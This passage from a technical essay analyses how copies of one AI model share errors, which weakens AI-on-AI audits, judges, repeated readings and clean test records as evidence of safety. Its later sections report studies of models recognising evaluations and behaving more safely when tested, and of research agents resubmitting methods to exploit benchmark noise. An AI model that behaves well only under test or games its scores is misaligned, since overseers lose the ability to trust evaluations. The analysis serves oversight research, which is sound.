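γ + (1−γ)qⁿ.

Adding components shrinks only the second term. The blind-spot example at the start of this section is a beta-factor model with β = 0.5, because half of each copy's misses are in the blind spot.

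Engineers applying IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic control systems, estimate β from a checklist about design and operation. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives the standard's expected range as 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse programmable electronics. Even at β = 0.05, three reviewers who each miss 10% of faults would all miss about 0.6% of them, six times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying their miss rates.

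### Grading an audit by what it shares

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the beta factor to audits of AI agents, including audits by other AI agents. Professional codes treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander instead propose grading independence from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, what technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and how hard it would be to tamper with the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. A company that won't disclose which model it uses gets at most 1 for technology.

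To compare the technology grades, Ghanem and Al-Bander assigned a beta factor to each and assumed that the system and its auditor each miss 10% of faults. The table shows the results for faults that the system missed. The last row assumes independence for comparison.

| Technology shared with the system under audit | Assumed β | Missed faults that one auditor catches | Faults missed however many such auditors there are |
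|---|---|---|---|
| 0: same model, prompts, tools and hosting | 0.90 | 10% | 9.0% |
| 1: another version of the model, with shared tools or hosting | 0.70 | 29% | 7.0% |
| 2: different model family, vendor and tools | 0.46 | 51% | 4.6% |
| 3: no shared learned component | 0.05 | 86% | 0.5% |
| Independent | 0 | 90% | 0% |

On these assumptions, a reviewer that catches 90% of faults overall catches only 10% of the faults that its copy has missed. Changing the technology matters more than changing who runs the audit. In the least favourable of the four classes of fault that Ghanem and Al-Bander consider, an outside firm using the audited company's own model finds and reports 9% of the missed faults. An internal team using different technology finds and reports 52%, or 31% if that technology is assumed to be less different.

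These percentages depend on assumed beta factors, which nobody has measured for audits. The 0.46 comes from Kohli's panel of nine judges labelling sentences, and the 0.90 for identical technology is a guess that may be too high. If two reviewers have the same miss rate p and their misses have correlation ρ, the second catches (1−p)(1−ρ) of the faults the first missed. In the prediction-market study, the errors of two runs of one model had a correlation of 0.68, which would mean the second reviewer catches 29% of those faults. But forecasting errors may behave differently from missed faults.

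The last column of the table is even less certain. Data on pairs of reviewers can't show how many faults every reviewer would miss, just as pairs of answers couldn't show where an unlimited vote ends up. With a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.44, the beta-factor model implies that 4.6% of faults are missed by every reviewer. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit Taiko Toeda with pointing out that the same two numbers also fit a smooth range of difficulty in which every fault can be caught.

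| Reviewers | All miss, with a blind spot | All miss, with smoothly varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 0.9% |

Extra copies are worth running if faults vary smoothly in difficulty, but not if the copies share a blind spot. An evaluator can find out which is the case by running nine copies on a large set of known faults.

Even a small test can show that the miss rates of copies should not be multiplied. On 100 known faults, three independent reviewers with a 10% miss rate would most likely catch every fault between them, while three copies with the 5% blind spot would all miss about five. But the faults have to be identified without relying on the model, and people who plant faults can only plant the kinds they have thought of.

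### Judges and similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similarity between two models affects the way one judges the other. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the paper measures agreement beyond that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

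Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over questions. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-choice questions, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If they give the same answer 79% of the time, κ is about 0.39. An older measure, error consistency, counts any two wrong answers as agreement, but this measure counts them only if they are the same.

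Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam, as right or wrong without an answer key. The 39 models that wrote the answers also took the exam in multiple-choice form, which gave a separate measure of their accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

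All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. The higher marks are partly deserved, because accurate models are more often right and also more similar to good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65.

This pattern could arise because a judge that shares a model's misconceptions will mark the resulting errors as right. It could also arise if a judge gives higher marks to a familiar style of writing. The study compared each model's overall marks, so it can't show which wrong answers the judges marked as right.

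Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on public leaderboards and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Errors in the answer key could explain some of this result and some of the similar one from Kim and colleagues. The models are also much less capable than current ones, and multiple-choice exams are only a rough substitute for reviewing code or reports.

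Even if the trend is real, better reviewers can be worth having. Suppose two reviewers' miss rates fall from 10% to 5% while the correlation between their misses rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The share of faults that both miss still falls, from 4.6% to 3.1%. If the reviewers were independent, that share would have fallen from 1% to 0.25%, so the correlation removes much of the proportional improvement but not all.

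### What another copy can still catch

A second copy of a model can usefully review the first copy's work if many of the faults are slips. A model may drop a minus sign on one run and not on the next, and a copy with a different seed will usually catch the error. Other faults come from the weights, which both copies share. If the model wrongly learned in training that a library function handles empty files, one copy will probably write code that relies on this and the other will probably miss the fault in review.

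Suppose 5% of the functions a model writes contain a slip and another 2% contain a misconception. A copy of the model that reviews them catches 90% of the slips but only 5% of the misconceptions. A different reviewer, weaker overall, catches half of each.

| Review | Functions with a slip left | Functions with a misconception left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00% | 2.00% | 7.00% |
| One copy | 0.50% | 1.90% | 2.40% |
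| Two copies | 0.05% | 1.81% | 1.86% |
| Three copies | 0.01% | 1.71% | 1.72% |
| One copy, then the different reviewer | 0.25% | 0.95% | 1.20% |

The first copy is well worth running because it removes about two thirds of the faults. After that, the weaker reviewer helps more than a second copy, even though it would catch fewer of the original faults (50% against 66%). A copy misses 34% of the original faults, so multiplying miss rates would give the misleading estimate that three copies leave faults in only 0.28% of the functions. Using Aksu's rule to multiply the odds after each check would be just as misleading here.

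The 5% is the number to measure, because reviewing is a different task from writing, and a model may well recognise a mistake it tends to make, especially if asked about that kind of mistake directly. An operator can estimate the figure by collecting faults the model has actually made and having copies review each one many times with different seeds. More copies will help with a fault that some runs catch and others miss, but if fifty runs all miss a fault, the fifty-first probably will too. At temperature zero with the same prompt, extra copies add almost nothing, even for slips.

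A rule-based checker, such as a program that matches invoices to orders, shares no weights with the model. Ghanem and Al-Bander would give it the top technology grade if it gets its data by a separate route. If the checker and the model read the same records through the same software, and that software truncates a long file, both will miss whatever was cut. They can also share a mistaken specification if the person who wrote the checker and the person who set up the model misunderstood the rules in the same way.

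## Many agents reading the same source

A model and a rule-based checker that read the same truncated file may well agree, but their agreement is no evidence about the part that neither saw. The problem grows when a company assigns one question to many agents (models that use tools to work through a task). People tend to become more confident in a conclusion with each agent that separately reaches it.

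Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at even odds and each agent answers correctly 70% of the time. If ten agents all answer yes and their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are (7/3)^10 to 1, or about 4,800 to 1. If all ten repeat one report, the odds are still 7 to 3.

### Juries that hear the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004) studied this problem for juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Condorcet's jury theorem treats each vote as a separate signal about whether the defendant is guilty. That would make sense if every juror had found a different clue at the crime scene, but jurors hear the same witnesses and must by law ignore anything they learn elsewhere. If the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the scene, that hair can mislead all of them.

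In Dietrich and List's model, therefore, the facts influence the evidence, and the evidence influences the votes. Given the evidence, the jurors vote independently, and each is more likely than not to agree with an ideal observer, who reads the evidence perfectly but doesn't know whether the defendant did it. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer, so its chance of being right about the defendant converges only to the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

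Knowing whether the defendant is guilty doesn't make the jurors' votes independent. If you know that the defendant is guilty and ten jurors have voted to acquit, you will suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Dietrich and List (2002) add that the share of guilty votes converges to a random limit determined by the evidence. This limit is the θ in de Finetti's theorem.

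For example, suppose guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the evidence points the right way 90% of the time, and each juror matches the ideal observer 80% of the time. One guilty vote raises the probability of guilt to 74%, and three unanimous votes raise it to 89%. But no number of votes can raise it above 90%. If a court requires 95% to convict, even a unanimous "ten-million-member jury", as Dietrich and List put it, isn't enough. If the jurors had the same accuracy but made independent errors, three unanimous votes would pass 95%.

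The jury model assumes that jurors are more likely than not to read any body of evidence correctly. Copies of one AI can break this assumption, for instance if the AI tends to misread a certain kind of table. A jury of copies converges to the AI's reading of the evidence, which may be wrong even when the evidence is good.

### Source errors and extraction errors

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) models both problems together. The title refers to the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a network poses as many. Bara calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the truth beyond the reports already received, however different its wording or reasoning.

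Agents that only process a source can't add information that the source lacks. But a model's weights also contain knowledge, so an agent summarising a document may correct it using something the model learned in training. That correction can be real information, but it counts only once however many copies make it, because every copy learned the same thing.

In Bara's model, each of m agents reads one source and reports a number:

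report = truth + source error + extraction error.

The source error has variance σ² and is the same in every report. Each extraction error, made in reading the source, has variance ν². A share γ of that variance is common to all the agents, so the extraction errors of any two agents have covariance γν². With normally distributed errors, the average of the reports contains everything they reveal about the truth. Its variance is

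σ² + γν² + (1−γ)ν²/m.

Bara measures information by the reciprocal of this variance. As m grows, the last term vanishes and the information approaches a ceiling of

1 / (σ² + γν²).

This is the earlier formula for repair estimates, but it splits the shared error into a part from the source and a part from the model because the two need different remedies. The table uses σ² = ν² = 1 and γ = 0.5 for copies of one model, and compares them with readers whose extraction errors are independent.

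| Reports | Copies, one source | Independent readers, one source | Independent readers, a separate source each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 50.00 |
| no limit | 0.67 | 1.00 | no ceiling |

One copy supplies 0.50 units of information and infinitely many supply 0.67, so all the copies after the first add only a third of what the first supplied. Replacing the copies with independent readers of the same source raises the limit to 1.00, which is as much as two independent readers supply when each has a different source.

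### How much extraction error do copies share?

Bara estimated γ by having a small language model read the same memo many times. The memos were invented and described the quarterly revenue of fictional companies, so the model couldn't know the answers from training. Each memo gave the revenue of one division directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over an earlier quarter. The model had to work out the total. Bara also made the memos inaccurate by a known amount, so that even a perfect reader would get the true revenue wrong.

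On memos about 100 companies, the extraction errors had a variance of about 5,108. If the errors had been independent, the variance among readings of the same memo would have been just as large. It was only about 28% as large, so the other 72% of the variance came from error that readings of the same memo shared. This gives an estimate of 0.719 for γ. Memos about another 300 companies gave 0.703.

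The variance of the source error was about 2,519. With these values, the formula implies that infinitely many readings of a memo give only 1.23 times as much information as one reading. If the extraction errors were independent, they would give about 3 times as much. In the measurements on the 300 companies, averaging 32 reports instead of using one reduced the variance of the error by 18%, compared with the 65% predicted for independent extraction errors.

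Treating the reports as independent leads to severe overconfidence. Bara's nominal 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. Allowing for the shared source but not for shared extraction errors kept coverage at 85% or above, and allowing for both restored it to between 94% and 95%. Bara decided to test the version that allowed for both only after the simpler one had failed, so its success is somewhat weaker evidence than a prediction fixed in advance, although the estimate of γ came from separate data.

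The experiment doesn't show how much of the 72% comes from sharing a model. Some memos may be harder than others for any reader, and Bara didn't measure whether a different model would make the same mistakes on them. Most of the errors were arithmetic mistakes by a small model. A stronger model would make fewer, which would reduce ν² and leave the source error as the main limit.

Bara proves that an operator cannot, in general, tell from the reports alone how many sources lie behind them. For example, two agreeing reports that are each right 70% of the time justify a probability of 70% if one copies the other and 84.5% if they are independent. A rule that uses only the reports must give the same probability in both cases, so it is off by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

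Some systems try to detect duplicates by comparing the text of reports. Bara tested one such method on sets of four reports. Rewriting the explanations in a different style changed the method's estimated number of separate groups by 1.4 on average, while using four sources instead of one changed it by only 0.04. The rewriting was artificial, but the result shows that agents told to write in different voices could make one source look like several.

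### Wrong answers that a model already favours

So far the agents have worked separately. In practice, an agent often sees another's conclusion before answering. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when that conclusion is wrong. In one example, a model has to calculate 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, but a calculator reports 137. They asked whether the model is more likely to accept 137 if it tends to make that mistake itself.

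They had models answer each arithmetic problem 48 times without help and used half of the answers to find each model's most common wrong answer. They then showed the model that answer and attributed it to a tool or a user. For comparison, they also showed it wrong answers it had not given, chosen to be about as far from the truth and equally easy to rule out from the last digit.

All nine models in this experiment adopted their own usual mistake more often than the matched mistakes. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own 65.4% of the time and the matched mistakes 6.4% of the time. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters adopted their own about 99% of the time and the matched mistakes 63% to 66% of the time. Qwen3-4B, which accepted nearly any number it was shown, had the smallest gap, at 6 percentage points.

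Being more easily persuaded of something you already think likely can be rational. By Bayes's theorem, a model's prior opinion should have a weight of 1, and these models gave theirs a weight of only 0.20 to 0.65. But being easily persuaded is dangerous when the source is another copy of the same model, because the copy's wrong answer is usually one the reader also favours. A rational reader discounts a report if its source often makes that particular mistake, so the reader should discount a copy's wrong answer most when it is most inclined to accept it.

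Asking the model to check the answer first may not help. On logic puzzles, models that had correctly rejected a proposed solution when asked to judge it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when they received it as evidence. Kawada and Kellis chose the wrong answers themselves instead of having copies exchange reports, and they tested only fairly small open models. If larger models behave the same way, letting copies read each other's conclusions would increase the share of their error that they have in common.

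### Research by many copies of one model

AI companies have begun to use their models for safety research, where the number of agreeing results could grow very quickly. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this could make a dangerous system look safe even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. They point out that each result can be correct within its stated uncertainty, yet the overall assessment can be far too confident if whoever combined the results misjudged how their uncertainties were correlated.

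Human researchers also share assumptions and methods. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI agents, because they share weights and training data as well and can produce far more results than anyone could check for hidden connections. They don't measure the correlation, so how much worse it would be is unknown.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The agents in a team read the same literature survey and posted their results to a shared forum. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received scores on three to five safety benchmarks. A team could continue for up to 48 hours.

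The agents' proposals were often very similar. Of the methods proposed against sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Of those proposed against power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one response over another. This agreement is not strong evidence for either approach, because the agents were copies of one model and had read the same survey. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature.

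The evidence that a method works came from training a model and measuring the result. For two of the ten behaviours, the agents switched to a different approach when it scored better. The measurements added information that was in neither the survey nor Opus 4.8's weights. How reliable the measurements are depends on what judged each result.

| Check | What produces the verdict | Shared with the researchers |
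|---|---|---|
| General ability in knowledge, mathematics and following instructions | Standard tests with fixed answers or rules | Very little |
| Safety benchmarks the agents tried to improve | Rules for some, a language model for others | Possibly the language model's errors |
| Benchmark hidden from the agents | A separate test of the same behaviour | Less, because the agents couldn't aim at it |
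| Simulated conversations (Petri) | Language models that provoke and grade the behaviour | Depends on the models used |
| Approval of each method's code | Claude Opus 4.8 | The same weights |
| Review of suspected cheating | Claude Opus 4.8 | The same weights |

Some of the best evidence comes from the hidden benchmark, whose data the operating system kept out of the agents' reach. For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on it. Methods tuned on only one benchmark did not generalise, as one would expect if each benchmark has its own source error and the agents had learned to exploit it. Chen and colleagues also tried selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. This tests whether a method works on other weights, but any flaw in the benchmark would affect the larger models' scores too.

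The weakest checks are those where Opus 4.8 reviewed work by Opus 4.8. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method so that noise might raise its score. The review covered the agents' written reasoning, where some had openly described what they were doing, so it probably caught most of the careless attempts. But copies can fail to recognize the same violations, so the true rate could be higher.

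To compare the agents' methods with ideas from outside the model, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. The comparison also used the same benchmarks for both, so it doesn't test the benchmarks themselves.

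In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Unlike the agents in the main experiments, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so a high score here is weaker evidence that the model would behave well elsewhere.

Sharing information also made the agents better researchers. In single trials on sycophancy, they achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement with the forum and 17.1% without it, and 29.4% with the survey and 20.7% without it. A company that wants good methods therefore has reason to let its agents share findings, as long as it doesn't count their agreement as separate evidence.

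### Raising the ceiling

By Bara's estimates, sixteen readings of sixteen different memos contain about thirteen times as much information as sixteen readings of one memo. The experiment supports this. Intervals that assumed independence contained the true revenue 40% of the time when all sixteen reports came from a single memo, and 93% of the time when each report came from its own memo, even though the same model had read all the memos.

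Most of the shared extraction error must therefore have been specific to each memo. If it had carried over between memos, the average of sixteen reports would typically have missed the true revenue by around 60, where revenue averages 500. It missed by about 23. Copies can be very useful for reading many different sources, even if having more of them read the same source adds almost nothing.

Agreement is strong evidence only if the sources are actually separate. In Bara's example, three analysts predict that a firm will default. Their agreement is strong evidence if one has examined the firm's accounts, another has payment data from its banks and the third has interviewed its suppliers, but not if all three worked from the same credit-rating report. Even separate datasets can share an error, for instance if they sample the same unrepresentative population.

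Experiments also raise the limit on what the copies can learn, because each one can produce data that no copy had before. A hundred copies that each run a different experiment can learn far more than a hundred that read the same paper. But if every experiment uses the same faulty test of honesty, they all share a source error. Varying the test would then help more than repeating the experiments.

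New sources also stop helping if the model makes the same mistake with all of them. Suppose a share δ of the extraction variance carries over from source to source. If one copy reads each of k otherwise independent sources, the variance of the average is

δν² + (σ² + (1−δ)ν²)/k,

and the ceiling is 1/(δν²). With σ² = ν² = 1 and δ = 0.1, this is 10 units, compared with 0.67 for copies that all read one source. Raising it further requires readings with different errors, such as a person's, another model's or a direct measurement of the quantity in question.

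## Clean test runs as evidence about a large deployment

Before releasing a model, a developer can run copies on test tasks and count failures, such as leaked passwords or wrongly deleted files. Even if thousands of test runs produce no failure, a large deployment may still see many, and their number may be hard to predict, because copies of one model can share the same flaw. Insurers can forecast next year's car accidents because most accidents happen independently, so chance variation evens out over many drivers.

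These two conclusions need conflicting assumptions. Tests of some copies are evidence about other copies only if the outcomes depend on each other. If they were independent, 3,000 clean runs would leave the chance of failure on the next run unchanged. Under exchangeability, the outcomes can depend on each other because all the copies share an unknown θ, here the model's failure rate over the whole mix of tasks. Each clean run therefore lowers the failure rate to expect in future sessions. But the tests still leave θ uncertain. If the true rate is three times the estimate, it is three times the estimate for every deployed run, so the total number of failures will be about three times the prediction however many runs there are.

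### The rule of succession and the rule of three

Suppose an evaluator begins with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. For a given θ, n runs are all clean with probability (1−θ)^n. Averaging this over the uniform prior gives

∫ (1−θ)^n dθ = 1/(n+1).

In the same way, n+M runs are all clean with probability 1/(n+M+1). Dividing this by 1/(n+1) gives the chance that M further runs are clean when the first n were:

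(n+1) / (n+M+1).

With M = 1, the formula becomes (n+1)/(n+2), the rule of succession that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. Singpurwalla and Lai took up the subject in *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) after reports that faulty software had caused two Boeing 737 Max accidents. They derive the general formula without θ by assuming that every possible number of successes in a finite series is equally likely.

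After 3,000 clean runs, the next run has a 99.97% chance of being clean. But the chance that the next 3,000 are all clean is only 50%, and the odds are about even for a clean record of any other length to double. A developer who wants to be 95% sure can promise only about 158 more clean runs. To be 95% sure of a million, the developer would need 19 million clean tests.

The expected number of failures in M further runs is M/(n+2), which is 333 for a million runs after 3,000 clean ones. The variance of the total has two parts:

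M × E[θ(1−θ)] + M² × Var(θ).

The first part of the variance, about 333, is the chance variation that would remain if θ were known. The second part, about 111,000, comes from not knowing θ. The standard deviation is therefore about 333, as large as the expected number. It would be about 18 if θ were known.

| Further runs | Expected failures | Standard deviation if the rate were known | Standard deviation with the rate uncertain | Chance of no failure |
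|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 50% |
| 30,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 10.5 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 333 | 18 | 333 | 0.3% |
| 100,000,000 | 33,300 | 183 | 33,300 | 0.003% |

Treating the runs as independent does little harm when the deployment is much smaller than the test, but it is badly misleading when the deployment is much larger. Someone who assumed the rate was exactly 1 in 3,002 would be 95% sure of seeing between 297 and 369 failures in a million runs. When uncertainty about the rate is included, the chance of a total in that range is only about 8%. There is an even chance of fewer than about 231 failures and a 5% chance of more than about 1,000. The most likely single total is zero, with a probability of only 0.3%.

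This comes from a correlation of only 1/3,003, or about 0.0003, between any two deployed runs, given the clean tests. By the formula for the effective number, that is enough to make the share of failures in a million runs as uncertain as it would be in about 3,000 independent runs.

The figure of 1,000 follows from a shortcut known to doctors as the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n patients, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, because an event with that rate has only about a 5% chance of not appearing in n patients. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when an operation has had no complications so far. For 3,000 clean runs, the limit is 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 failures in a million runs.

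### The choice of prior

A uniform prior is an odd starting point for a working product, because it implies an expected failure rate of one half before any testing. Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that puts more weight on failure rates near 0 and 1. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) compares it with the uniform prior, which Laplace used. After 3,000 clean runs, Jeffreys's prior gives an expected 167 failures in a million further runs, compared with 333 under Laplace's, and a 5.5% chance of no failures, compared with 0.3%. Both priors are meant to represent knowing nothing, yet the chance of a clean deployment differs between them by a factor of 18.

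An evaluator usually knows something about the failure rate before testing. Suppose experience with similar models suggests a rate of around 1 in 10,000. One natural prior with that average is equivalent to adding 9,998 clean runs to a uniform prior. After the 3,000 real tests, the expected number of failures in a million is 77, with a standard deviation of about 77. The prior knowledge lowers the forecast but doesn't make it more precise relative to its size.

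*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using such knowledge openly, because deliberately cautious figures can lead to bad decisions later. For example, suppose model A had no failures in 3,000 tests and model B had 80 in 100,000. The upper 95% limit on the failure rate is 1.00 per thousand for A and 0.96 for B, so a company that compares the limits will choose B. But with a uniform prior, B's expected failure rate is more than twice A's.

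The answer changes far more if the prior gives real weight to a failure rate of exactly zero. The uniform and Jeffreys priors give it none, and under Laplace's formula the chance of never failing shrinks to zero as M grows, whatever the test results. Scientists found this result hard to accept for laws of nature. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) recounts that Haldane, a biologist, proposed a rule that gives a general law a positive probability, and that Jeffreys proposed essentially the same rule a year later.

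If the prior probability of a zero rate is w and the rest is uniform, Bayes's theorem gives its probability after n clean runs as

(n+1)w / ((n+1)w + 1 − w).

| Prior probability of a zero rate | Probability after 3,000 clean runs | Expected failures in a million runs | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 333 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 75.0% | 83 | 75.1% |
| 1% | 96.8% | 11 | 96.8% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 1.0 | 99.7% |

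Assigning a prior probability of one in a thousand to a zero failure rate thus turns a near-certainty of failure into a 75% chance of no failures. This result is too optimistic because the uniform prior puts most of its weight on rates that would have produced many failures in 3,000 runs, so the clean tests rule out nearly all of it. If the alternative to a zero rate is instead a rate of 1 in 100,000, a model of either kind will almost always pass all 3,000 tests. Starting from even odds, the clean tests then raise the probability of a zero rate only from 50% to 50.7%.

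Assessors of safety-critical software can guard against this by using the least favourable prior that fits whatever they can justify. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives the formula. Suppose an assessor can justify a 50% probability that the failure rate is zero, and nothing else. The least favourable prior then puts the other 50% on a rate of about 1 in 150,000, which is low enough that the software would probably pass 3,000 tests but high enough that it would probably fail at least once in a million runs. After 3,000 clean tests, the assessor can claim only a 50.6% chance of a million runs without failure, and a single failure in testing would reduce that to zero.

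This caution requires many more clean runs, even for smaller claims. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean runs justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be clean. Salako and Muhammad also consider an assessor who accepts only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: up to one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. This assessor needs 46,861 clean runs to make the same claim.

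A failure rate of exactly zero can be a reasonable hypothesis for simple software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a nuclear reactor's protection system simple enough that it might contain no faults. A zero rate is much harder to defend for a language model, which usually gives even very unlikely texts a tiny probability. It is easiest to defend when something outside the model prevents the failure, for example when the model's account has no permission to make payments.

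### Models that recognise tests

All these forecasts assume that test runs and deployed runs belong to one exchangeable sequence. If a model behaves differently in the two settings, clean tests give a good estimate of its failure rate in testing but not in deployment.

Test runs are easy to tell apart from ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, GPT-5.2 read records of runs by another copy and classified each as an evaluation or ordinary use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py.

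Models noticed tests while working less often than they recognised them when asked. On two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

Some evidence suggests that recognising a test also changes a model's behaviour. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Faking* that a reasoning model sometimes recognised a safety test and then behaved more safely. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment in the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more often. Suppressing features can disturb a model in other ways, so reduced recognition may not explain the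 whole increase in misbehaviour.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), however, cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding statements about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, barely changed its answers. That experiment used open models and changed only what they wrote, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

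A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. Donnelly and colleagues report results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that they could use the internal activity of six open models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance, although at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about being evaluated too often.

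Small changes to a prompt can change whether a model recognises an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judged that it was being evaluated. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers. When the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, described the interaction as an evaluation, the figure rose to 94.3%. On ordinary conversations, it rose from 14.8% to 62.1%. That system prompt mentioned evaluation explicitly, but *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing instructions to reflect on one's own thinking eliminated evaluation awareness even in capable models. Test runs with one system prompt may therefore not be exchangeable with deployed runs that use another.

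### Why more runs of the same test don't help

Suppose an evaluator assigns a 10% probability to a model never failing and 1% to it passing every test but failing on one deployed run in 100. The remaining 89% is the probability that it fails at the same rate in tests and deployment, with a uniform prior on that rate. After 3,000 clean test runs, these probabilities become about 91%, 9% and 0.3%, respectively. The expected number of failures in a million deployed runs is then about 908, nearly all from the possibility that the model passes every test but fails in deployment.

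After 3 million clean runs, the expected number of failures in deployment is 909. The extra tests eliminate the ordinary models, but the model that never fails and the one that fails only in deployment would both pass every test, so no number of clean runs can change the 10 to 1 odds between them.

Software engineers have found a related problem with tests that may repeat each other. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), an assessor allows that test results may be positively correlated. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's conservative confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit rises, then falls towards zero. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* explains that confidence falls because a very long clean record is increasingly likely to mean either that the system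 has no faults or that each test repeats the last one's result. Clean tests no longer undermine confidence in this way if the assessor considers a fault-free system possible.

### What more varied tests can add

If the 3,000 clean runs are 100 runs on each of 30 kinds of task, the number of trials to use in Laplace's rule may be 30. Suppose the model either handles a given kind of task safely or usually fails on it. Repeated runs on the same kind then add little evidence. With a uniform prior on the share of kinds on which the model usually fails, the chance that a new kind is one of these is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Spreading the 3,000 runs over 3,000 kinds would reduce that chance to 1 in 3,002.

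This applies only if the tested kinds are a fair sample of those in deployment. Varying the tests helps reduce gaps in coverage, but if they all look like tests, they won't expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

Benchmark scores also depend on how many kinds of question there are. In June 2026, Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, derived limits on how far an average of exchangeable items is likely to be from its expected value. For n items scored between 0 and 1, the probability of missing by t or more is at most

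2 exp( −t² / (2(1/(4n) + σ²)) ),

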